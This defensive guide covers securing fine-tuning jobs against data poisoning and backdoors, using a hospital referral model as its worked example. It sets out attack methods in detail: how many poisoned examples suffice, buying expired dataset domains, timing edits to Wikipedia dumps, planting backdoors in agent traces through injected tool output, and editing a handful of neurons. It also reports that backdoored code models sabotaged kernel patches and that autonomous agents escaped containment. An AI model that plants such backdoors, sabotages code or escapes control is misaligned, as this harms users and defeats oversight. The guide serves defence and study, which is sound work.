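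Some of the advice conflicts with later research. One suggestion, for when there are only a few poisoned examples, is to add enough clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. But Souly and colleagues found that clean data barely dilutes a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues found that it can even strengthen one.

The guidance also suggests that a slow decline in performance probably means drift, while a sudden change points to an attacker. This rule works for attacks that damage the model in general, but a backdoor tied to one clinic's letters might hardly change the hospital's overall accuracy, so nobody would see a sudden change.

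The harder problem in setting a budget is deciding how much of each step is enough. Under the guidance, organisations should grade their data by sensitivity and match encryption to the grade. Sensitivity mostly reflects the harm disclosure would cause. The guidance has no equivalent grade for harm from alteration, so a dataset of public road signs for a self-driving car would get a low grade even though a few changed labels could kill someone.

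Other standards support the same broad approach, and none of them makes the protection of training data depend on compute. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST added a practice to its secure software guidelines (SP 800-218A) for confirming the integrity of training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment data before use. Its classification of attacks on machine learning, updated in 2025, covers poisoning at several stages. In Europe, the standards body ETSI turned its 2025 specification on AI security into a European Standard, EN 304 223, with 13 principles that cover AI systems from design to retirement. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications and names both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

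EU law also bases some requirements on consequences. The AI Act requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate, for AI systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, whatever the size of the model. Those duties do not apply yet. Whether they will cover the hospital's sorter depends on details such as whether it counts as a medical device or as emergency triage, not on its 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

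### Whether small jobs deserve equal treatment

The first reason to protect large runs more heavily is the risk of theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways attackers could get at a leading developer's weights and defines five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Such attackers would make the effort because a stolen file saves them the whole cost of developing the model and may give them abilities they couldn't otherwise obtain. The hospital's base model offers neither benefit because it is free to download.

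Large runs also cost more to repeat. At two dollars per GPU-hour, training DeepSeek-V3 again would cost about $5.6 million, not counting the experiments that preceded it. The hospital can repeat its job for under ten dollars. If it finds 300 false labels, can identify each one, and has a clean copy of the rest, it can remove them and have a replacement model the same day. But replacing 4,000 labels would cost far more than the training.

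Jobs also differ in how far a fault can spread. A fault in the hospital's own tuned model mostly stays in that model, but the NSA and its partners warn that every model built on a faulty base may inherit the fault. Inheritance is far from automatic, because later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. But if a base model has a million downloads, even a small rate of inheritance would spread a fault widely.

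The main argument for protecting small and large jobs equally is the risk of tampering, since a few hundred altered examples can be enough in either. Supporters can also argue that small jobs often give more people the chance to alter the data, but this claim has the least evidence behind it. It depends on how organisations usually run such jobs, and a badly organised large developer could have far more people with write access than a careful hospital.

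Small jobs also recur. If an attacker has a 2% chance of getting tampered data through any one monthly job, the chance of at least one success over twelve independent jobs is about 22%. Repetition also helps the defender, because next month's job can replace a bad model if it starts from the clean base model and uses clean data. If each job continues from last month's tuned model, the fault can carry over.

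The time between training and use also affects how much protection a job needs. A large developer usually spends weeks testing a new model, sometimes with outside testers, while the hospital might train on Monday and let the new model sort letters on Tuesday. A backdoor in a general chatbot may go untriggered for a long time, but the trigger in the referral model could be a clinic's name that appears in the post every day. A wrong label could then delay care for a patient who doesn't know a model was involved.

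Some protections take little time, even for a small job. This weakens a common objection to treating all jobs equally, which is that nobody can run a small job like a secret laboratory. The hospital's 20,000 letters come to about 40 megabytes of text. A program can compute a fingerprint for that in less than a second, and the cloud platform can refuse to start a job when the fingerprint doesn't match. Asking a second person to approve a settings change takes a few minutes. Guarding weights against a foreign intelligence service, by contrast, can require special buildings, vetted staff and restrictions that slow down everyone's work.

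These arguments are mostly compatible. The risk of theft and the cost of repeating a run justify more protection for large runs, but a contractor still shouldn't be able to change a hospital's labels unnoticed. An organisation that gives each job one overall security level will therefore spend too much on secrecy or too little on integrity.

### A worksheet for scoring a job

The worksheet below gives a job three separate scores, each from 1 to 3. It is a starting point for discussion, and no standards body has tested the cut-offs.

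| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: what could wrong outputs do before someone notices? | Staff redo some work | Lost money, disrupted service or unfair decisions | Injury or death, or a fault passed to many other models |
| Data confidentiality: what would an unauthorised reader learn? | Nothing that isn't public | Ordinary business information | Medical records or other highly sensitive facts |
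| Weight confidentiality: what would a thief gain? | Little beyond a free download | A useful product or traces of sensitive training data | A rare or dangerous capability |

The integrity score rises by one, up to a maximum of 3, if outsiders can supply or change the data or if a new model goes into use without a person's approval. If the training data scores 3 for confidentiality, the weights score at least 2, because the model may have memorised some of that data.

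Here are the scores for the hospital's job, a leading developer's full-scale run and a much less serious fine-tuning job, in which a marketing team trains an adapter on its own published brochures. An editor approves each version of the adapter and reads every draft it produces.

| Score | Hospital referrals | Full-scale run | Brochure adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Data confidentiality | 3 | 2 | 1 |
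| Weight confidentiality | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The hospital scores 3 for integrity because a delayed urgent referral can injure someone. The full-scale run gets the same score because other organisations will build on the model. Its training data is largely public text, but it scores 2 for confidentiality because the selection and any licensed material are business secrets. The patients' letters score higher, so the hospital needs stricter secrecy for its data than the developer does for most of its own. Other small jobs, such as the brochure adapter, may need only light protection.

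The scores shouldn't be added up. A job that scores 3 for integrity and 1 for everything else has the same total as one that scores 3 for weight confidentiality and 1 for everything else, but the first mainly needs checks on changes and the second mainly needs protection against copying.

Some of the scores depend on how people use the model. If a nurse reads every referral before anyone acts on the model's label, the hospital could argue for an integrity score of 2 before adjustments. The contractor's access would raise it back to 3. The hospital should also check that the nurse reads the referrals, since people who see a mostly reliable label all day may stop questioning it.

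With the scores in hand, "comparable protection" can mean equal controls in some places and different ones elsewhere.

| Protection | Hospital referrals | Full-scale run | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified fingerprints for data, settings and checkpoints | Every job | Every job | Yes |
| Second person's approval for changes | Required | Required | Yes |
| Tests for planted behaviour before release | Every new model, on referral letters | Every new model, on a much wider range of tasks | Equal duty, different scope |
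| People reading the training data | A large sample | A tiny sample, with automatic filters doing most of the work | No, more for the hospital |
| Secrecy of the data | As strict as for patient records | Mostly protection of business secrets | No, more for the hospital |
| Defence against theft of weights | Encryption and narrow access | Dedicated defences, possibly against states | No, more for the large run |
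| Saved copies during training | Few, since a rerun is cheap | Frequent and well protected | No, more for the large run |

Two organizations can use the same controls without spending the same amount. A large developer may need a team to approve changes across thousands of data sources, while the hospital needs two people who understand the referral data and have time to review it. Testing will probably be the hospital's largest expense, because it recurs every month and the staff time costs far more than the compute for training.

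Judging a job by its compute can also understate the protection it needs. An engineer at a leading developer who runs a one-hour fine-tuning experiment on an unreleased model usually has the complete weights loaded on the machines. A thief who copies them gets nearly everything the full-scale run produced, so the experiment should take its weight score from the base model. Conversely, a developer that trains a large model from scratch and publishes the weights has little reason to guard the final file from copying, but still has to make sure nobody alters it before or after publication.

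The person responsible for how the model is used should fill in the integrity row, with help from security staff, because an infrastructure team may not know what happens to a referral marked "routine". They should reassess it whenever the use changes. If the hospital later lets the model book appointments directly, the monthly job may still use the same data and code and cost ten dollars, but its mistakes will reach patients without going through a clerk first.

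## Accepting data and base models from outside

Almost every fine-tuning job uses something its owner didn't make. The hospital's contractor supplies labels, a public hub supplies the base model, and outside developers wrote most of the training code. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet public datasets and pretrained models.

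An intake procedure limits who can add data or models to a job and leaves a record to search if a fault appears later, though it won't find every backdoor. The steps, in order, are to list every source, record its owner and licence, fetch a fixed version, hold it in quarantine, open it without running its code, and have a named person decide whether to admit it.

### Listing sources, owners and licences

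The list should cover everything that can change the model. For the hospital, that means the letter export, the contractor's labels, the staff's labels, staff corrections to the live model's output, the base model and the training libraries.

Corrections are easy to overlook because they come from inside the organisation. But anyone who gains access to a clerk's account can submit them, and they arrive a few at a time, so nobody approves them as a single delivery. The hospital can record which account made each correction and cap how many any one account contributes to a month's dataset. The cap will sometimes discard good corrections from a diligent clerk, but this is a small loss in a dataset of 20,000 letters.

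An incomplete list of sources causes problems when a source turns out to be bad. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many other generators were derived from the same data, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list them all.

How detailed the list should be depends mostly on the size of the dataset. One line per source is quick to write, but it only lets the hospital remove whole sources. Recording the origin of every label adds one column to a table of 20,000 rows and would let the hospital remove the work of a single dishonest labeller. A developer with billions of web pages may only be able to record the website or crawl each page came from.

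The owner's entry should name whoever can change the source and whoever will announce a change. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a supplier can alter its cleaning procedure, or the meaning of a field, without issuing a new version. Licences matter for security as well as for law, because some forbid the customer to keep a copy, and without one the customer cannot return to the original version or investigate it. Skipping this paperwork for a quick experiment does little harm if nothing from the experiment is used later.

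The NSA and its partners suggest going further and requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. This is a weak promise because it covers only known problems, so a supplier that has never checked for any can sign it honestly. A contractual duty to report a breach within a few days would probably be more useful to the hospital.

### Fetching a fixed version

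A dataset's contents can change while its name stays the same. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of the listed domains had expired. Anyone could buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses, and users would then train on pictures that the dataset's compilers never saw.

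Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of this kind, for $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. An attacker would need far fewer if the near-constant counts of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found in language models also hold for image models, which they didn't test. The NSA and its partners put the cost of an effective attack at about $1,000 in many other cases.

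These prices are now mainly historical, because domains and datasets have both changed. The agencies' guidance is for compilers to publish a fingerprint of each item and for users to discard any download that doesn't match. A strict check loses some good data, because a picture's fingerprint changes when a website recompresses it. Many text datasets are now stored on hubs as complete files, with no list of addresses to go out of date. But the owner can still replace those files, and a job that requests the latest version will get the replacement. Hubs usually give each version its own identifier, and the job should request that instead.

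A fixed version of a dataset can also contain malicious edits from the start. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, and Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could edit pages shortly before they are copied, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the damage. They estimated that such edits could affect 6.5% of Wikipedia. The NSA and its partners advise publishers to randomise the order in which they copy pages or to hold back new edits for review. A user of the data can do neither, but could compare two successive copies and keep only the passages that appear in both. This excludes the newest text, which would matter for a news model but hardly at all for a list of medical terms.

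The argument for always using the newest version of a dataset or base model is that owners fix mistakes. A job that stays on an older version keeps that version's faults, so somebody has to read the owner's notices and decide when to update.

### Holding new files in quarantine

Quarantine is a storage area that no training job can read. The supplier can add files to it but cannot change or delete them. How long files should stay there depends on whether anyone is examining them.

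Waiting before accepting a new release of popular software can give other people time to find malicious code in it. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes an attack on 17 November 2026 in which someone published two releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents with added code that stole cloud credentials. The toolkit has about 190,000 downloads a month. According to the Finnish trade outlet ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, both releases were gone from the public package index in under an hour. An organisation that waited three days before accepting any new release would not have installed either one.

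Waiting also delays security fixes, so someone needs the authority to make exceptions. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which makes software development tools, told Help Net Security that teams should install from an internal mirror of approved versions. A mirror needs upkeep, but it gives the team one place to apply the delay and the exceptions.

Nobody outside the hospital will examine its labels, so quarantining them for a week helps only if staff check them during that time.

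The NSA and its partners say organisations shouldn't store suspicious data. But deleting it at once destroys evidence the hospital may need to find other deliveries from the same person. A sealed copy that only an investigator can open seems a reasonable exception, unless the material is illegal to hold.

### Opening files without running their code

Loading some model files can run code hidden in them. Python's pickle format, for years the usual way to save a model in the PyTorch library, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python runs these instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can add others. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024, researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main public hub for open-weight models, that ran hidden code on any machine that loaded them.

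Defaults have improved since then. PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, does not run arbitrary instructions from such files unless the user overrides the setting. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Hugging Face's dataset-loading library used to run scripts that came with the data but dropped support for them in 2025.

Some models still come with their own Python code, often because their design is too new for the standard libraries. Organisations may feel safe running it on a machine without an internet connection. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that compromised model code is enough to steal secrets, such as personal identifiers and passwords for software services, from the data used in local fine-tuning. For the hospital, those secrets would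 be patients' details.

The strictest rule is to accept only safetensors files for models and plain text for data, and to refuse any model that needs its own code. This shuts out some new models until the standard libraries support them. A looser rule allows the code once a competent person has read it and pinned it to that version. A research group that studies new designs may need the looser rule, but a team that sorts referral letters can choose from plenty of well-supported models.

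Converting an old file to a safer format requires loading it, which should happen on a temporary machine with no credentials, patient data or outgoing connections. Even looking through a folder can be risky. *AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security company NSFOCUS, describes malware that ran in June 2026 when a developer opened a contaminated project folder in a code editor.

A model file in a safe format can still contain unsafe weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file from a backdoor in the weights. Ordinary scanners can look for malware, but a backdoor in the weights involves no malicious program for them to find.

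### Exposed data and altered data

After a breach at a supplier, customers need to know whether someone altered training data or only saw it. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, kept confidential documents about clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The report didn't describe any altered training data. But some of the documents were instructions for labellers, and a person who can edit those could change thousands of labels without editing a dataset directly.

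The attack on Microsoft's toolkit in November 2026 also began with theft. Help Net Security describes stolen credentials and no altered training data. But the malicious code requested new access tokens from cloud services, and a token that permits writing to a storage bucket would let a thief change whatever the bucket holds. StepSecurity, one of the companies that analysed the code, cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether the cloud services issued any tokens.

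Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* attributes a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to some 700 autonomous OpenAI agents that had broken out of containment. The article doesn't mention any changes to the datasets and models that Hugging Face hosts, but that doesn't prove they were intact. Anyone who downloaded files around that time should check the company's own notices and, if possible, compare the files with a copy from before July.

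These cases include more reports of theft than of altered data, but theft is easier to notice. Using stolen credentials from an unfamiliar place can set off an alert, whereas adding 250 false labels to a dataset does not.

### Deciding whether to admit a base model

Finally, a named person decides whether to admit the data or model and records the exact version, the checks done and the purpose. The purpose matters because a model good enough for brochures may not be good enough for referrals. A second approver makes it harder for one careless or dishonest employee to let something in, but not if each approver assumes the other has checked. For a job like the brochure adapter, automatic admission from a short list of trusted publishers is probably enough.

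Anyone choosing a base model has to consider more than the developer's reputation. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published in November 2026, discusses attacks on software-writing agents in which either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. A team that screens its agent's training data but accepts any checkpoint is therefore still exposed to these attacks. They can also do wider damage than a wrong label would, because an agent may have access to a company's files and accounts.

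Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining, could plant a backdoor in a capable agent model. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use the method, called Lazarus. An attacker needs write access to the stored weights, but anyone who uploads their own copy of an open model to a hub has that access.

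The hospital should therefore download the base model from the developer's own account. Strangers' copies are popular because many are already compressed to run on cheaper hardware, and without them the hospital has to compress the model itself. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model with the original, unmodified weights. The comparison is easy if a copy is supposed to be unmodified, because any difference is a reason to reject it.

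Tampering is harder to detect when the model is somebody's fine-tuned version, since many weights will differ for legitimate reasons. Microsoft says that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show large changes in a few places. It also suggests using AI agents to look for such anomalies. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for these audits. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who tries to evade them.

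A backdoor planted by ordinary training might not stand out in such a comparison either. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's account of its own test, describes open models fine-tuned to repair software faults. The models repaired code from most projects normally but added a line to code from the Linux kernel. They were responding to the kind of project rather than to a particular word.

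Shared adapters are smaller files but carry the same risk. An adapter has no clean original to compare it with, because its purpose is to change the base model. The hospital can train its own for a few dollars, so it doesn't need a stranger's. A hobbyist without 20,000 labelled examples gains much more from a shared adapter and usually has less to lose.

Scanners can help a little in deciding whether to accept a base model. Backdoored models tend to leak their poisoned examples, so the scanner described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) extracts text a model has memorised and ranks fragments that could be triggers. It needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

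When the scanner flags a model, the main recourse is to discard it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Reese and colleagues agree that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their data. Other models of the same size are free, so the hospital can reject a flagged model at intake without proving that anybody tampered with it.

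Cloud providers may take over some of this work. According to a Russian news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), Microsoft is developing origin checks for models on its Foundry platform, container scans, and a rule that admits only models from trusted publishers. Customers would still have to decide whether an admitted model suits their purpose.

### The contractor's 4,000 letters

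The hospital can remove some of the risk before the contractor sees any letters. It should pick the 4,000 at random from the month's 20,000, so that the contractor can't choose its own, and hide the names of patients and clinics. A contractor who doesn't know where a letter came from will find it harder to target one clinic. However, the clinic's name may help to decide the right department, and a distinctive writing style may reveal the clinic anyway.

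The source record should name the contractor and a contact there, identify the version of the labelling instructions, and give a code for each labeller. The contract should let the hospital keep every delivery and require the contractor to report breaches and any use of subcontractors.

Each delivery should be a plain table with two columns, the letter's number and its label. The hospital joins the labels to its own stored copy of the letters, so the contractor can change only labels and cannot add letters or invented phrases. Each delivery gets a number and goes into quarantine, and corrections arrive as a new delivery. A short program can confirm that each of the 4,000 letters appears once with a permitted label.

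Random selection also gives the hospital an easy way to check the labels. In the earlier example, a clinic sends 2% of referrals, so about 80 of the contractor's letters come from it. If a quarter of those are urgent, the contractor should mark about 20 as urgent. Chance would not plausibly explain a count of zero, and although a count of 10 could be luck, one that low would occur in only about one batch in 200. Across 50 such clinics, an honest contractor would produce at least one result like that in about one month out of five, so staff should reread that clinic's letters before they accuse anyone.

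This check works only for groups that the hospital thinks to compare. If the contractor mislabelled urgent letters that mention a particular drug, the counts by clinic might look normal. Staff should therefore also relabel some letters without seeing the contractor's labels. At a minute each, 400 letters would take about seven hours, and all 4,000 would take 67. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate the contractor's general accuracy well, but staff could easily miss a targeted attack. If the batch had 20 false labels, the sample would contain two on average, which could easily pass for honest mistakes. Relabelling everything would catch far more but would leave little reason to hire a contractor.

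The manager of the referral service is responsible for how the model is used, so the decision to admit the delivery should be the manager's and not left to the engineer who needs the data for Monday's job. If the manager hasn't decided when the job is due to start, the delivery stays in quarantine and the job trains on the 16,000 letters that staff labelled. The new model may be slightly less accurate that month, but nobody has to approve 4,000 labels in a hurry.

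## Screening a dataset before training

Once the manager accepts the contractor's labels, the hospital combines them with the rest of the month's letters into a dataset ready for training. Staff can still screen it for poisoned examples by reading it or running a program over it. A screen's detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless examples it flags. Neither figure means much alone, because a screen that flags every example has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%.

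### Duplicates and outliers

The easiest check is to search for repeated text. An attacker who needs hundreds of examples may write a few and copy them with small changes. A program can find exact copies among 20,000 letters in seconds and close copies in minutes, though it will also flag letters from clinics that use a standard template. The search won't catch an attacker who has a language model write each example from scratch.

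Outlier checks look for examples that differ from the rest. One flags text with high perplexity, such as a string of random characters. Another trains a model briefly on the dataset and flags the examples with the highest loss, meaning those whose answers the model still predicts badly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that both checks caught few poisoned examples at a false positive rate of 5% when the poison was hidden in data that developers might use to raise their benchmark scores. The poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones, and their answers nearly always had lower losses, probably because the brief training had already taught the model the planted behaviour. A check for unusually low losses would have done far better, but a defender wouldn't know in advance whether to look for high losses or low ones.

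*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures on data from many contributors. In most configurations, three outlier detectors and a language model judge found no poisoned examples, because the examples looked like ordinary questions and answers from the same field.

The best recent result comes from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*. For each example, their program computes the gradient, which is the change that the example would make to the weights of the model's output layer. It splits this change into its 16 strongest directions and measures how evenly the strength is spread among them:

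score = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ log *p*₁₆) / log 16.

Here *p*₁ is the strongest direction's share of the total, and so on. The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 have equal shares. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one has to teach both the ordinary task and the planted response, which spreads the change across more directions.

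The method flagged every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so screening 20,000 letters would take between 7 and 17 minutes. On clean datasets, it kept 97% of examples on average but only 89% on the hardest dataset. Two older methods, which group similar examples together, kept 73% and 79%. If the newer method wrongly flagged 3% of the hospital's letters, the hospital would have 600 to check, and at 11% it would have about 2,200.

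However, every attack in these tests added the same odd text to the answer, an invitation to click a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and padded the examples to disguise them. The method still detected all of them, but that attacker had kept the link. A false "routine" on a referral letter is one ordinary word from a permitted list, which probably gives the method much less to detect.

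For datasets that combine pictures and text, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a detection rate of at least 90% on each of 19 poisoned datasets. Three older filters had average detection rates between 7% and 47%, and the best of them wrongly flagged 23% of clean examples. The new filter wrongly flagged 16% of clean examples on its worst dataset. Like GradSentry's, these figures come from the method's developers, so independent tests may be less favourable.

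### A second reader for the labels

A second reader who relabels a random sample of the contractor's letters can easily miss a targeted attack, such as 20 false labels among the 4,000.

The hospital can better choose which letters to check by first training a model on the 16,000 letters its own staff labelled. If this model is right 95% of the time, its labels would differ from the contractor's on about 199 of the 3,980 honestly labelled letters and 19 of the 20 falsely labelled ones. At a minute each, staff could read those 218 letters in less than four hours.

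Real results would be less clear, because an attacker could choose borderline letters that both the model and the second reader find hard to label, and the model may do worse on unusual cases. The model also mustn't be trained on the contractor's labels, since it could pick up the planted behaviour from some of them and then produce labels that match the rest. If someone has tampered with the staff's labels too, the comparison has no reliable baseline.

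### Training with and without one source

The hospital can also use the model trained on staff labels to check for a backdoor. It can train another model on all 20,000 letters, run both on last month's referrals, and count their disagreements clinic by clinic. Even two models trained on the same data disagree on some letters because of the random seed. If they normally differ on 3% of letters, a clinic that sent 400 would show about 12 disagreements. If the contractor has planted a backdoor that changes 75 of that clinic's 100 urgent letters to "routine", the count would rise to more than 75.

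The second model has to train on the contractor's letters and all the others, because clean data can bring out a backdoor that suspect data alone does not produce, as described earlier. Each version also needs several runs to show how much models trained on the same data normally disagree. At under $10 a run, five runs of each would cost less than $100. A developer whose training run costs millions can't do this for every source, but could try the comparison on a small model.

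This comparison doesn't require anyone to read the suspect letters or know how an attacker altered them, but it reveals only behaviour that the test letters trigger. It would probably expose a backdoor triggered by a clinic name, because clinic names appear in ordinary referrals, but it would not expose one triggered by an invented phrase.

### Safety classifiers and poisoned agent traces

Safety classifiers, also called guardrail models, are language models trained to recognise harmful content such as threats or instructions for making weapons. They can remove it from conversations collected online. But many poisoned examples contain nothing harmful in themselves, and the best evidence on how classifiers handle such examples comes from research on AI agents.

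Developers often train an agent on traces, which are records of what another agent saw and did while carrying out tasks. A large "teacher" model produces the traces, and a cheaper "student" model learns from them. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025, revised 2026), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues studied three ways to plant a backdoor in the student. An attacker could supply poisoned traces, publish a base model that already has the backdoor, or tamper with the websites and tools the teacher uses while collecting traces. In each case, the planted behaviour was to send a user's private information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared.

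The experiments used two simulated settings. In τ-Bench, an agent serves shop or airline customers by calling software tools, and in WebArena, it carries out tasks on copies of websites. The student models had between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

**Supplied traces.** In the shop setting, the team added poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean ones. The attack success rate was 0% with 40 poisoned traces, 1.02% with 80, and 97.13% with 100. The rate rises so steeply between 80 and 100 that a defender shouldn't rely on the exact threshold. In the web setting, which had about 45,000 clean steps, 225 poisoned examples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%.

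Larger models were not safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter student and more than 99% of the time on the students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On the web, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger in natural language worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. The strange triggers that an outlier check finds most easily were therefore also the hardest to plant.

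**Tampered environments.** An attacker can poison a dataset without editing it directly. The team hid instructions in a tool's output or in a web page, and the teacher sometimes obeyed them while collecting traces. This produced 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000 in the shop and 1,242 poisoned examples out of 54,000 on the web. The web examples also passed a filter in which two other language models gave each trace a goal and discarded traces that didn't make sense.

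After training on this data, student models followed the same hidden instructions 100% of the time in the shop and about 92% of the time on the web, up from 17% and 41% before training.

Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety classifiers over the poisoned datasets. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Classifier | Supplied traces, web | Supplied traces, shop | Tampered environment, web | Tampered environment, shop |
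|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

In most cells the two rates are so close that flagging examples at random would have worked about as well. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop traces because customer-service conversations contain addresses and card numbers. Hospital letters would probably cause the same problem.

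The one partial success was AprielGuard on the tampered web pages, where it caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false positives. Those traces contained the attacker's hidden instructions in plain text, which the classifier could recognise. About 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain (the paper gives 372). The team notes that this is well above the 225 that had some effect in the supplied-traces experiment. The two experiments planted the poison differently, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that the screened data would still be dangerous.

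**Backdoored base models.** Models that already had the backdoor kept it after further training on thousands of clean examples. The attack worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and 100% of the time on the web, even though the clean web data came from the same source as the poisoned data. This was a severe test, because a quarter to a half of the data used to plant these backdoors was poisoned. A backdoor planted with 100 examples might fade sooner.

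The team also tried Watch the Weights, a check that compares the tuned weights with the base model's, finds the main directions of change, and flags any task that activates them unusually strongly. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. Its baseline for normal activation came from a sample of clean data that didn't resemble the tasks closely enough.

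As a last resort, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5 models judge each action as the agent worked. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on the web with no false positives, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Sending data to an outside service can be part of a legitimate task, so the judgment depends on whether the user asked for it.

These results show that a poisoned dataset can pass several well-known filters, but the classifiers were built to recognise harmful content, not poisoned training data. The experiments also covered only supervised fine-tuning. Many developers follow it with reinforcement learning, which Boisvert and colleagues expect to leave the backdoor in place because the agent still completes its tasks.

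### Language models as judges, and subliminal learning

A general language model can act as a judge, given written instructions on what to look for. Unlike a word count, it can take meaning into account. Draganov and colleagues tested a GPT-5.1-mini judge on a dataset with an odd trigger word, and it caught all the poison with a false positive rate of 6%. In another dataset, the poison was hidden in text about Israeli dishes. A judge told how the attack worked caught all of it, while a check for unusual word frequencies caught none.

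A judge can only use what is in the text, and some poison has no visible sign. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to the trait. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

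They attributed the transfer to the teacher and student having started from the same weights. If two copies of a model differ slightly, training one to imitate the other's output on any task tends to make it more like the other in general. They found no transfer between models that had started from different weights.

Later findings differ on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt in training and testing, 13% when it had none in testing, and 9% before any training.

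In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any untreated student did, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which belong to separate model families, 14% of students did, typically by 2.5 points.

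*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models for three animals. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding, because they did thousands of training runs with different settings to see whether transfer could happen at all.

The effect isn't limited to numbers or to favourite animals. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased ordinary text. Students' preference for the teacher's animal rose by 11 to 19 percentage points, and the rise was about as large when the text contradicted the preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent task also transferred, but notes that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

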